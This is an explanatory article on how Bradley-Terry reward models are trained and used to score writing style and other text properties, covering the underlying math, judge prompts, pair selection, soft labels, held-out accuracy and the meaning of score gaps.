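# Using Bradley-Terry reward models to score style and other properties of text

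## How a model of preferences becomes a measure of text

A reward model is a language model that returns a single number for a piece of text, usually a chatbot's response to a user's prompt. Developers train it on pairs of texts in which a judge, either a person or another language model, has picked the better one. If one text scores higher than another, the judge is more likely to pick it. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of chatbot training in which the chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this kind of training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

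A finished reward model can be used outside chatbot training. It takes any text and returns a number, as an evaluation metric does, and people have used reward models to measure writing. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers working on reward models and on evaluation metrics do the same job under different names and mostly ignore each other's work, since fewer than 10% of the papers they cite come from the other field. Gehrmann does see a difference in breadth. A metric usually targets one quality, such as the accuracy of a translation, while a reward model must handle every sort of request, including those the chatbot should refuse.

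### Measuring by comparison

People measured quality through comparisons long before language models existed. In 1927 the psychometrician Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which treats the excellence of handwriting specimens as a position on a continuum, like weight or shade of grey. An observer's reaction to a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so an observer comparing two similar specimens sometimes reverses their choice. How often each one is preferred shows how far apart the two are on the continuum.

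Examiners later applied the idea to essays. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tried it on English Language exam essays by secondary school students in England. Markers chose the better of two essays at a time. They were asked to judge each essay as a whole, could rely on gut reaction, and did not have to explain their choices. A statistical model then turned the choices into a measure for each essay. Rankings made this way can be very consistent. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, report a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners. No More Marking, in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, says it has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017.

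High reliability means that repeating the exercise would produce much the same ranking. It doesn't show what the judges were responding to, and Walland and Benton list this lack of transparency among the concerns about the method.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The formula behind most reward models belongs to the same family. Ernst Zermelo worked it out in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Taking the logarithm of each strength gives a score $s$ that can be any number, and the formula becomes

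$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The sigmoid, or logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring text a 62% chance, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

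The gap between two texts' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. Suppose A leads B by 1.1, which is odds of about three to one, and B leads C by the same amount. Then A leads C by 2.2, or about nine to one. The model therefore predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

Giving each text a single score limits the preferences the model can represent. Ten texts form 45 pairs, and the model must derive all 45 probabilities from ten scores (effectively nine, since the zero point is arbitrary). A judge might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its wit, and C to A for its brevity. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like this.

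*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which choices between texts would follow this formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a 75% chance means that three in four annotators would choose A. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

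### From fitted scores to a network that reads

In its classical use, the Bradley-Terry model fits one score to each item on a list. Public chatbot rankings use it this way. Sun and colleagues cite one that covered 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. The items can also be texts. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a collection in which crowdworkers compared arguments for logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality, and the model turns their choices into a separate ranking for each kind of quality. In this classical use, however, a text that was never compared with another gets no score.

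Reward model datasets contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Reward models instead compute the score from the text itself. By 1973, statisticians were already computing an item's score as a weighted sum of its measured features, much as an analyst might estimate a new team's strength from its line-up and budget. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Because the same function scores every text, what it learns from the training pairs carries over to texts that nobody has compared.

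Lambert describes the usual way to build a reward model. A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an internal list of numbers for each one. The developer takes the list for the last token, where the model has processed the whole prompt and response, and adds one linear layer. This layer multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and sums the results to give the score.

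During training the network scores the chosen and the rejected text of each pair separately, and the loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen text leads by 2.0 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.0, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Training uses no information about why the judge preferred one text, so the network can lower the loss by using any property that helps predict the winner, including properties nobody wanted to measure.

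### Pairwise accuracy

The standard check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs held out of training in which the text the judge chose gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report that their best model averaged 94.1% across the four categories of RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 such pairs. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) trained scorers for six educational properties of web text, including factual accuracy and pedagogical structure. On 50,000 held-out pairs per property, the scorers built on the better of their two base models averaged 91.7%.

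These results are good but limited. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the pairs in the educational study, so the 91.7% measures agreement with that model and doesn't show whether teachers would agree. Accuracy also counts only which text in each pair scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5, and any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves accuracy the same. Accuracy is also limited by the difficulty of the pairs. If judges favoured one text three to one in every pair, a scorer with exactly the right scores would still match a single judge's vote only 75% of the time.

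### Two ways to obtain a score for style

An attribute scorer is a reward model trained on pairs of texts labeled for one named property. To label each pair, a judge answers a question such as "Which text has a more polished and beautiful writing style?", which *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses. The educational scorers are also attribute scorers. The network may also learn other properties, but its labels concern the target attribute, as far as the judge understood the question.

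A general preference model learns from judges who were asked only which response is better, and their answers mix correctness, helpfulness, tone, safety and prose in unknown proportions. Researchers then use its score as a measure of style or writing quality. This makes some sense when two responses have the same content, because the preference then depends mostly on how they are written, but in practice two responses rarely have the same content.

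The early evidence for this second practice is discouraging. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality, more than half of them from experts, and found that leading language models and reward models performed close to chance. The general preference model they tested was Skywork-Reward, a strong performer on RewardBench. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) examines how well scorers detect whether a piece of writing meets detailed requirements. Two newer Skywork models reached 75.4 and 82.5 on its correlation measure, against 94.6 for a scorer built for the task and 95.7 for human annotators. Because that scorer was built for the task, the gap probably overstates its advantage over the Skywork models.

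A metric built for one task does not always beat a general model. Gehrmann tested a small translation metric from 2022 on a reward-model benchmark, where it had to pick the better of two translations. For English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese into English, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

### What people do with the number

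Most uses involve sorting texts by a single number or applying a cut-off to it. To filter training data, Garrod and colleagues scored 322 million web documents and kept the 16% that scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure. They also used their scorers as rewards while training a model to answer teachers' requests.

Chakrabarty and colleagues generated several revisions of a paragraph and used a writing-quality scorer to choose among them. Experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) applied the same family of scorers to two whole collections, one of news articles and one from MS MARCO, a dataset built for search research. Most texts scored between 5.5 and 7.5. The correlation between the score and the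 number of flaws marked by annotators had a magnitude of 0.48 for the news articles but only 0.19 for MS MARCO, so the score may be a decent guide to flaws in the news articles but a poor one in MS MARCO.

The ten-point scale comes from a different training method, regression on ratings, in which people rate each text and the network learns to predict the rating. This gives the scale fixed endpoints, which a Bradley-Terry score lacks. Ratings are coarser than choices, however. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate responses from 1 to 5 and also choose between them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The two formats gave similar results as training data. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, three Bradley-Terry variants trained from scratch scored between 91.5 and 92.7, and combining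 both methods scored 94.1.

A language model can also compare two texts and write out its reasons before giving a verdict. Changing the criterion only requires editing the instructions. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns scorers for images, notes that such judges typically return only a binary verdict or a coarse grade, and that a model that works by comparison cannot score an item alone. These judges are also expensive to run. Garrod and colleagues considered it too expensive to use one on hundreds of millions of documents, so they trained their scorers to imitate the judge.

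Which approach is more accurate seems to depend on the task. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to write justifications scored only 88.1 on RewardBench, and Lambert also ranks such judges below ordinary reward models. But in *From Coarse to Fine*, a large Qwen2.5 model acting as judge scored 93.6, well ahead of both Skywork models.

Unlike a written verdict, which gives a reason even if it is not the true one, a Bradley-Terry score comes without any explanation. If an editor revises a paragraph and its style score rises by 1.1, the model predicts that a judge would pick the new version over the old one three times in four. The score doesn't show whether the sentences have a better rhythm or the paragraph is simply longer, has gained some bold type, or has drifted towards a subject that the judge associates with good writing.

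## Writing the question, collecting the pairs and training the scorer

An attribute scorer learns about its target attribute only through a judge's answers to a question about pairs of texts, so the wording of the question, the choice of texts and the choice of judge determine much of what the score measures. Wettig and colleagues developed an influential version of this procedure, QuRating, to select good training text for language models from a huge web collection. They had a language model compare a sample of documents, then trained a much smaller network to predict its choices. In September 2026 Garrod and colleagues published Edu-QuRating, an adaptation for educational text.

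### Wording the question

The judge in QuRating was GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI. It answered four questions, each in a separate prompt:

- Which text has a more polished and beautiful writing style?
- Which text contains more facts and trivia?
- Which text has more educational value?
- Which text requires greater expertise and prerequisite knowledge to understand it?

Wettig and colleagues wanted qualities that apply to almost any text, produce few ties, complement each other and require more than counting surface features. They settled the wording by trial and error, changing a prompt and checking the judge's choices on a few examples. Single words could change those choices. In their trials, the judge favoured literary writing when the prompt used "beautiful" and academic writing when it used "polished". They included "style" to focus the judge on the writing rather than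 the subject. Adding "trivia" to the question about facts helped the judge pick out facts about niche topics and fictional worlds.

A scorer trained on the style question therefore measures something like closeness to literary or academic prose. A chatty product review may be well written for its purpose and still score lower than a dull journal abstract. Measuring clarity, wit or economy requires a different question, and probably a different scorer.

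To validate the prompts, the team collected texts that they considered clearly good or clearly bad on each criterion and had the judge compare them in 1,600 pairs. The judge agreed with the team 97.6% of the time on style. But a judge that only ranked genres would also have passed this test, because the good texts were featured Wikipedia articles, fiction, academic papers, speeches, court decisions and Shakespeare, and the bad ones were customer reviews, spam, and tables or lists.

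The prompts also told the judge to ignore the texts' language, length and order. This only partly worked, as the judge still favoured one position and the final scores were biased towards English. The team controlled for length more reliably by pairing texts with the same number of tokens.

Garrod and colleagues replaced the one-line questions with detailed rubrics. Their six core criteria are overall educational level, suitability for primary pupils, suitability for secondary pupils, factual accuracy, engagement, and pedagogical structure. The rubric for structure, for example, covers clear sequencing, accessible language, well-chosen examples, consistent notation and little irrelevant detail. They, too, tell the judge to ignore length, order and language, except where a criterion concerns the reader's level.

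A rubric leaves the judge less room to interpret a word like "engaging", but someone still has to decide what the word means. Here it means relatable examples, interaction, an inviting tone and memorable imagery, so a plain essay that holds readers' attention through argument alone might score low.

### Comparing or rating

A judge could also rate each text on its own, which would need far fewer prompts than comparing every pair. Wettig and colleagues tested both approaches on ten documents they had ranked by style themselves. The ranking runs from the opening of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *This Side of Paradise*, through a scientific abstract, a Wikipedia article, a news report, reviews, a Reddit post and a child's story, down to spam and a string of random characters. GPT-3.5-turbo either rated each document from 1 to 10 or compared all 45 pairs.

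They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Comparisons reached 0.79 and ratings 0.61. Ignoring ties, this means the judge ordered about 40 of the 45 pairs as the researchers did when it made comparisons, and about 36 when it gave ratings. Comparisons also varied less over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 against 0.06 for ratings.

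This is decent evidence for comparing, but it comes from only ten documents, the researchers chose the "correct" ranking themselves, and the judge dates from 2023. The researchers expect the size of the advantage to vary with the model and the prompt.

### Choosing the pairs

The QuRating team drew 500,000 documents from a web collection and made 250,000 pairs, 200,000 of them at random. For the other 50,000, they took both texts from the same specialist source: Wikipedia, books, the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the code site GitHub or the research archive arXiv. The judge compared the texts in each pair on every criterion.

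Random pairs are easy to collect and cover the whole range of quality, from novels to junk, but the two texts in a pair differ in many ways at once. If the text with the better style usually also has longer words, fewer typing errors and no prices, a network can predict the winner from any of these. Matching pairs on topic or source removes some of these shortcuts, but the matched pairs are harder to judge. GPT-3.5-turbo gave a confident style preference in about 77% of pairs of ordinary web pages, 48% of pairs of arXiv texts and only 27% of pairs of GitHub texts.

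Some researchers use only matched pairs. The crowdworkers' comparisons in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* cover 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, and both arguments in each of the 13,952 pairs are about the same topic.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, matched their texts even more closely. They had language models propose hypotheses about the open question in each scientist's own paper and sent the scientist five of them. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers turned these ratings into pairs, comparing only hypotheses rated by the same scientist. This removes differences in topic and in how harshly scientists rate.

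Five hypotheses make ten pairs. Bao and colleagues trained on only the four pairs in each set that were adjacent in rank, because the other six follow from these by transitivity. When they included all ten, the network reached about 90% accuracy on its training pairs but stayed below 60% on new ones. Adding pairs without adding texts apparently encouraged it to memorise. Wettig's team avoided the problem by using each document in only one pair.

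The length of the text is another choice. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to choose between long documents by the order in which they were presented, so Wettig and colleagues showed it excerpts of 256 to 512 tokens, at most a few hundred words. Garrod and colleagues also capped excerpts at 512 tokens. To score a whole document, both teams split it into pieces of up to 512 tokens, scored each piece and averaged the results. This average can reflect good sentences throughout a document, but not how an essay develops over ten pages or whether the ending answers the opening. This is a particular problem for scoring pedagogical structure, which often spans a whole lesson.

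### Turning answers into labels

A judge that favours the first text it reads will bias the labels. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. Suppose the judge picks text A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second. The average, 0.7, keeps the preference for A and cancels most of the preference for whichever text comes first.

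A model with position bias can still show reasonable agreement with human labels. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tested 12 models, and one of them, Mistral-22B, picked the second argument too often. It still matched the crowdworkers' label (A, B or tie) in about 43% of cases, compared with 36% for random answers. But Bradley-Terry scores fitted to its choices had a correlation slightly below zero with scores fitted to the crowdworkers' choices. Answering "B" too often still matches some of the labels, but it gives almost no information about which arguments are better.

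Averaging over orders, and over repeated answers, gives a fraction where a single answer gives only a winner. Researchers call such a fraction a soft label. Wettig and colleagues generated 20 answers for each pair and criterion. If 16 of them favour text B, then the label $p$ is 0.8, and the training loss becomes

$$L = -p \log \text{sigmoid}(s_B - s_A) - (1-p) \log \text{sigmoid}(s_A - s_B)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary reward-model loss, which keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. With $p = 0.8$ the loss is lowest when the predicted chance is also 0.8, at a score gap of 1.39, and the loss rises if the gap gets larger. Soft labels therefore train the network on how far apart two texts should be as well as which is better. A tie is $p = 0.5$, which pulls the two scores together.

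Garrod and colleagues estimated the fraction with a twentieth of the calls by reading the probabilities that the language model computes for the tokens "A" and "B" before it answers. On 500 test samples, the result differed from the repeated-answer estimate by less than 0.03 on average. The QuRating team had no access to these probabilities in GPT-3.5-turbo.

A label of 0.8 from a language model describes that model's confidence in choosing B, and doesn't mean that four in five readers would choose B. Score gaps from a network trained on such labels have the same limitation.

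Wettig and colleagues also discarded uncertain labels, training only on pairs where the judge gave one text at least 75% of its votes. They reasoned that less decisive votes contained little information about quality and might reflect position bias. For style, this left about 177,000 of some 246,000 labelled pairs. Every remaining label corresponded to a score gap of at least 1.1, so the training data included no pairs labelled as nearly equal in style. This makes the approach better suited to separating good web pages from bad ones than to comparing two drafts of the same paragraph.

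### One network, several scores

Developers can score several attributes at once by giving one network a separate final layer, called a head, for each attribute. Wettig and colleagues attached four heads to Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, so one pass over a text produces all four scores. Sharing the network did not reduce accuracy. On style, the shared model matched the judge's choice on 94.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 94.4% for a separate style model.

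The separate heads do not necessarily measure separate properties. In QuRating, the judge's answers on most pairs of criteria had correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so a text that won on style also tended to win on educational value. The correlation between style and required expertise was lower, at 0.29. These correlations could arise because well-written pages really are more educational, or because the judge formed a general impression of each text that influenced every answer, as human examiners sometimes do.

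The educational scorers overlap too. Garrod and colleagues applied their six core scores to about 15,000 teaching materials from outside the training collection and found that four underlying dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. Engagement rose with suitability for primary pupils, and both fell sharply as the educational level went up. The researchers had defined engagement as separate from level, but selecting for it will also tend to select easier material.

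Bao and colleagues tested this more directly, using human labels. They trained one model on all three of their attributes and three more on one attribute each, then tested every model on every attribute. The joint model did about as well as the specialised ones. A model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, depending on the scientific field. Chance is 50%, so more novel hypotheses seem to be slightly less feasible, as one would expect of research ideas.

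In biology, their model trained only on probability of being true picked the more novel hypothesis 62% of the time, close to the 64% for the model trained on novelty. This is harder to explain than their other results, but it shows that a scorer can predict an attribute fairly well without seeing a label for it. The novelty model, however, picked the hypothesis more likely to be true only 49% of the time. Good accuracy on style labels is therefore weak evidence that a scorer measures style in particular, unless someone also tests it against labels for other attributes.

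### Why dissimilar pairs dominate training

Training adjusts the network a little after each batch of pairs, and some pairs change it more than others. Ideally, the pairs the network gets most wrong would change it most. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the Bradley-Terry loss also gives extra influence to pairs whose texts the network represents very differently.

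The reason lies in the final layer. Write $h$ for the list of numbers that this layer receives, called the text's representation, and $w$ for the layer's weights. Differentiating the loss for one pair with respect to $w$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \big(\text{sigmoid}(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) - 1\big)\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which is close to 0 when the chosen text scores far above the other and close to −1 when it scores far below. The second is the difference between the two texts' representations. Suppose two pairs have the same error because the network scores the texts within each pair equally. If the representations in the first pair are ten times as far apart as those in the second, the first pair's gradient for the final layer is ten times as large.

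For the rest of the network, the mathematics gives only an upper limit on the size of the update, under a smoothness assumption. That limit also grows with the distance between the two responses' representations. In measurements by Xie and colleagues, the update still grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly equal prediction error. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and received the weakest updates. Many of these pairs contain a correct solution and a nearly identical one with a single decisive mistake.

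The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's weight in the loss by the distance between its two representations, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall scale steady. In tests with two small base models and two training sets, NormBT raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points and accuracy on reasoning by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Most of the newly correct answers came from pairs with similar representations.

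Two common adjustments to the loss, label smoothing and a margin, did not help consistently. Label smoothing makes every label less certain by the same amount, and it lowered average accuracy with both base models. A margin adjusts the loss according to the strength of the judge's preference. Bao and colleagues included a margin based on the gap between a scientist's two ratings, so a margin's usefulness may depend on how reliable the ratings are.

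This probably matters for style scorers, although Xie and colleagues tested only general preference models. Two versions of a paragraph, one with better rhythm, should have similar representations, while a page from a novel and a page of product listings should have different ones. If a training set contained both kinds of pair, the pair of unrelated pages would then influence the scorer more, even though the pair of versions isolates style much better.

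Reweighting also has a risk. The judge's choice between two nearly identical texts may be close to arbitrary, and NormBT would amplify that noise along with the useful signal. Reweighting therefore makes most sense for carefully labelled pairs.

### What held-out accuracy measures

On held-out pairs, excluding those on which the judge was undecided, the QuRating scorer agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo at least 93% of the time on every criterion. Agreement on style rose from 94.5% to 97.3% when the test was limited to pairs where one text had at least 90% of the votes. The educational scorers averaged 91.7% with Gemma-3-4B as the base model and 89.5% with the smaller model used in QuRating. More labels would have brought little improvement, since the validation loss fell from 0.307 with 20,000 pairs to 0.245 with 200,000 and then barely changed up to 400,000. Because the labels were soft, even a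 network that matched every label exactly would still have some loss wherever the judge was unsure.

All these percentages measure agreement with a judge model, and agreement with readers may be lower. If a scorer matches its judge on 92% of pairs, the judge matches readers on 70%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the scorer would match readers on about 67%.

Wettig and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random starting weights, so that it learned only from the labelled excerpts. It still matched the judge's choice on style in 86.5% of confident pairs, which makes the high figures look even less impressive. The result suggests that fairly simple patterns of vocabulary and format predict most of the judge's choices when the pairs are random.

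Model judges are cheap. The full set of QuRating judgements, a million pairs across four criteria with 20 answers each, cost $2,820. Model judges can also be very consistent, which makes them easy to copy. But they may agree with each other more than with people. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, the best judge was Llama-70B, and the rank correlation between its Bradley-Terry scores and those fitted to the crowdworkers' choices was only 0.48. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company. Part of the gap may come from noise in the human labels, because only one crowdworker judged each pair.

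Human labels produce much lower accuracy. In biology, the field-specific models of Bao and colleagues reached 69% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. In social science, they reached 64%, 62% and 67%. Three leading general preference models scored near chance on the same task, between 47% and 55%. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best of them, scored 49% on novelty.

A 92% scorer does not necessarily measure its attribute better than a 67% scorer, because their pairs and judges differed. The scientists were choosing between hypotheses about the same problem, often with small differences in rating, and each pair reflects one person's opinion. The educational judge was a neural network comparing random web pages. As a reference point for human judges, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.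 Their models exceed that figure, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers in different fields. Two noisy reviewers will also agree with each other less often than an accurate predictor agrees with either of them.

Garrod and colleagues found one source of evidence outside their judge, the labels on about 15,800 teaching materials that gave their intended school level. The scores for educational level and primary suitability had correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 with those labels, which is reassuring for the two criteria that concern level. The team had no comparable labels for engagement or structure and left assessment by teachers to future work.

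### Using the scores to filter and reward

Wettig and colleagues then scored a collection of 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion of them in various ways and trained a new language model on each selection. The model trained on a random selection averaged 44.9% across ten tasks testing reading comprehension, common sense and knowledge.

Taking only the texts with the highest style scores lowered the task average to 43.4% and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 8.96 to 10.53. The team had more success with a method that favours high scores but still lets in a wide variety of text. A document scoring one standard deviation above another was about 1.6 times as likely to be selected. Perplexity improved slightly, from 8.96 to 8.90, but the task average rose only to 45.0%. The same method with educational value instead of style reached 46.7%, nearly as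 good as training on 50% more randomly chosen data.

Style was thus the least useful of the four criteria for choosing training data. The score could still be a good measure of style, because polished prose may teach little of what the ten tasks test. Similarly, the success of the educational score doesn't prove that it measures educational value. The researchers warn against treating the ratings as measures of literary value or using them to study texts.

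The gains from educational filtering were also small. Garrod and colleagues' filter, which set thresholds for accuracy, engagement and structure, passed 16% of documents. It would have passed 12.5% if the three scores were unrelated and 50% if they were identical, so the scores are mostly unrelated in this collection. A model trained on a mixture containing the filtered text averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for one whose mixture used the existing educational collection. Another model, trained with text selected using accidentally wrong thresholds that were stricter on structure and looser on the other two scores, averaged 39.6%. The team trained only one model on each mixture, and the improvement came largely from two benchmarks, so some of it may be luck.

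Using the scores as rewards to train a model had a larger effect, but it also had a side effect. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, to answer teachers' requests. They rewarded some versions using the educational scorers, some using a separate check on length, format and adherence to instructions, and some using both. Another language model then compared each version's answers with the original chatbot's on 73 new requests.

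| Reward used in training | Preferred on pedagogy | Preferred on following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Length, format and instructions | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Educational scorers | 77.7% | 40.5% |
| Both | 81.1% | 68.2% |

With the educational scorers alone, the chatbot's answers improved as teaching material but did a worse job of answering the request. For example, a teacher who asks for three activities of under twelve words each may get a well-sequenced lesson instead. This may be because the scorers learned from web pages, which aren't written in response to requests, so nothing in their training penalised ignoring one. Garrod and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but did not test it. The pedagogy figures also warrant some caution because the judge's instructions overlapped with the rubrics behind the reward.

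## What the number means and which scores can be compared

A reward model score of 3.1 or −0.4 doesn't by itself show whether a text is good or poor. Training determines the differences between the scores of texts that a judge might have compared, but not the zero point. A general preference model usually has a separate arbitrary zero point for every prompt.

### A free constant for every prompt

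Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. General preference models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the loss for a pair depends only on $r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$. Now add a prompt offset $c(x)$, which can differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt. The gap becomes

$$[r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) + c(x)] = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

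The offsets cancel, so they don't affect the loss, the ranking of responses within each prompt, or the pairwise accuracy.

Suppose two reward models score the same two cover letters and two condolence notes. Both models give each cover letter the same score, but the second model scores each condolence note 2 points higher than the first does.

| Text | Prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
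| A | Cover letter | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | Cover letter | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | Condolence note | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| D | Condolence note | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both models give A a 73% chance against B, and C a 73% chance against D, so they fit any set of same-prompt comparisons equally well. But the first model ranks D last of the four, while the second ranks it above both cover letters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's chance of beating D is 82% in the first model and 38% in the second. More comparisons within the two prompts would not show which model is right.

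*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists which uses of a score this affects. It is safe to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, or to compare two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts. It is not safe to keep the top-scoring share of responses to many different prompts, or to apply one cut-off to all of them. An editor can therefore use a general preference model to compare two drafts of the same cover letter, but needs further justification to conclude that the cover letter is better written than a condolence note.

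The model still has to output some offset for each prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) describes a reward model as a collection of Bradley-Terry models, one per prompt, that share a single network. The offsets are a by-product of that network learning the gaps. They may follow a pattern, even a useful one, but the comparisons did not determine it.

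### Scorers trained across documents

For a fixed list of texts, the number of free constants in the scores depends on which texts the judge compared. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if chains of comparisons connect all the texts, and some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, those scores are unique up to adding one constant to all of them. Researchers usually fix this constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. If the judge only compares responses to the same prompt, no chain connects responses to different prompts, so each prompt's responses have their own constant.

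Scores are easier to compare across documents when they come from an attribute scorer like QuRating, which takes no prompt and learns mostly from random pairs of documents. Each document appears in only one pair, so no chain of comparisons connects documents from different pairs, but the same network scores them all. If it added 2 to the score of every recipe, its predictions for recipes paired with news articles would change, and the loss would rise. Training on random pairs therefore determines the scores up to roughly one constant shared by all documents, so a recipe's score can be compared with a news article's, at least as a prediction of which one the judge would choose.

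Wettig and colleagues drew some pairs from within a single source, comparing Wikipedia pages with Wikipedia pages and books with books. Those pairs alone would not show how scores from one source compare with scores from another. The pairs of scientific hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' study have the same limitation, because the same scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair. Training on those pairs does not establish whether a biologist's hypothesis is more novel than a sociologist's.

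Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason against having judges compare responses to different prompts, and argue that it could improve the labels. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, and larger differences are easier to judge. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the true scores have a certain spread, and 77.8% when that spread doubles.

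The argument assumes that responses to different prompts have true scores on a common scale and that annotators can compare them as easily as responses to the same prompt. These assumptions are doubtful for helpfulness, because it is hard to decide whether a correct proof is more helpful than a good lasagne recipe. They are more reasonable for style, although a judge may still end up choosing between genres. The experiments used reward models in place of human annotators, so they don't show how well people would make these comparisons.

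### The unit is agreement among judges

A score gap is the log-odds that a judge picks the higher-scoring text, so it depends on both how much the two texts differ and how much judges agree about the difference. Suppose two versions of a paragraph are identical except for one misspelt word, and 90% of judges choose the correctly spelt version. The gap is 2.2. If instead one version is plain and the other ornate, and 60% of judges prefer the plain one, the gap is only 0.4, even though the two versions have hardly a sentence in common. A larger gap therefore doesn't always mean a larger difference in style.

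The unit also depends on the judges. Sun and colleagues fix the size of the variation between annotators in their derivation, which in effect makes that variation the unit of measurement. More consistent judges would produce larger gaps for the same texts. A gap of 1.0 can therefore represent different amounts of difference on two style scorers, even if they rank every text identically.

Attention varies between pairs as well as between judges. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a judge prefers one text to another are

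$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the judge would find after full deliberation, $\beta$ is how much attention the judge gives to that difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first text or the more familiar format. With no default tendency, a difference of 0.3 under full attention ($\beta = 1$) gives log-odds of 0.3, or a 57% chance that the judge chooses the better text. So does a difference of 3 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the texts are close in value and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. For example, an essay that contradicts itself halfway through may be far worse than the other essay, but judges who skim will split almost evenly, and the scorer trained on their choices will give the two about the same score.

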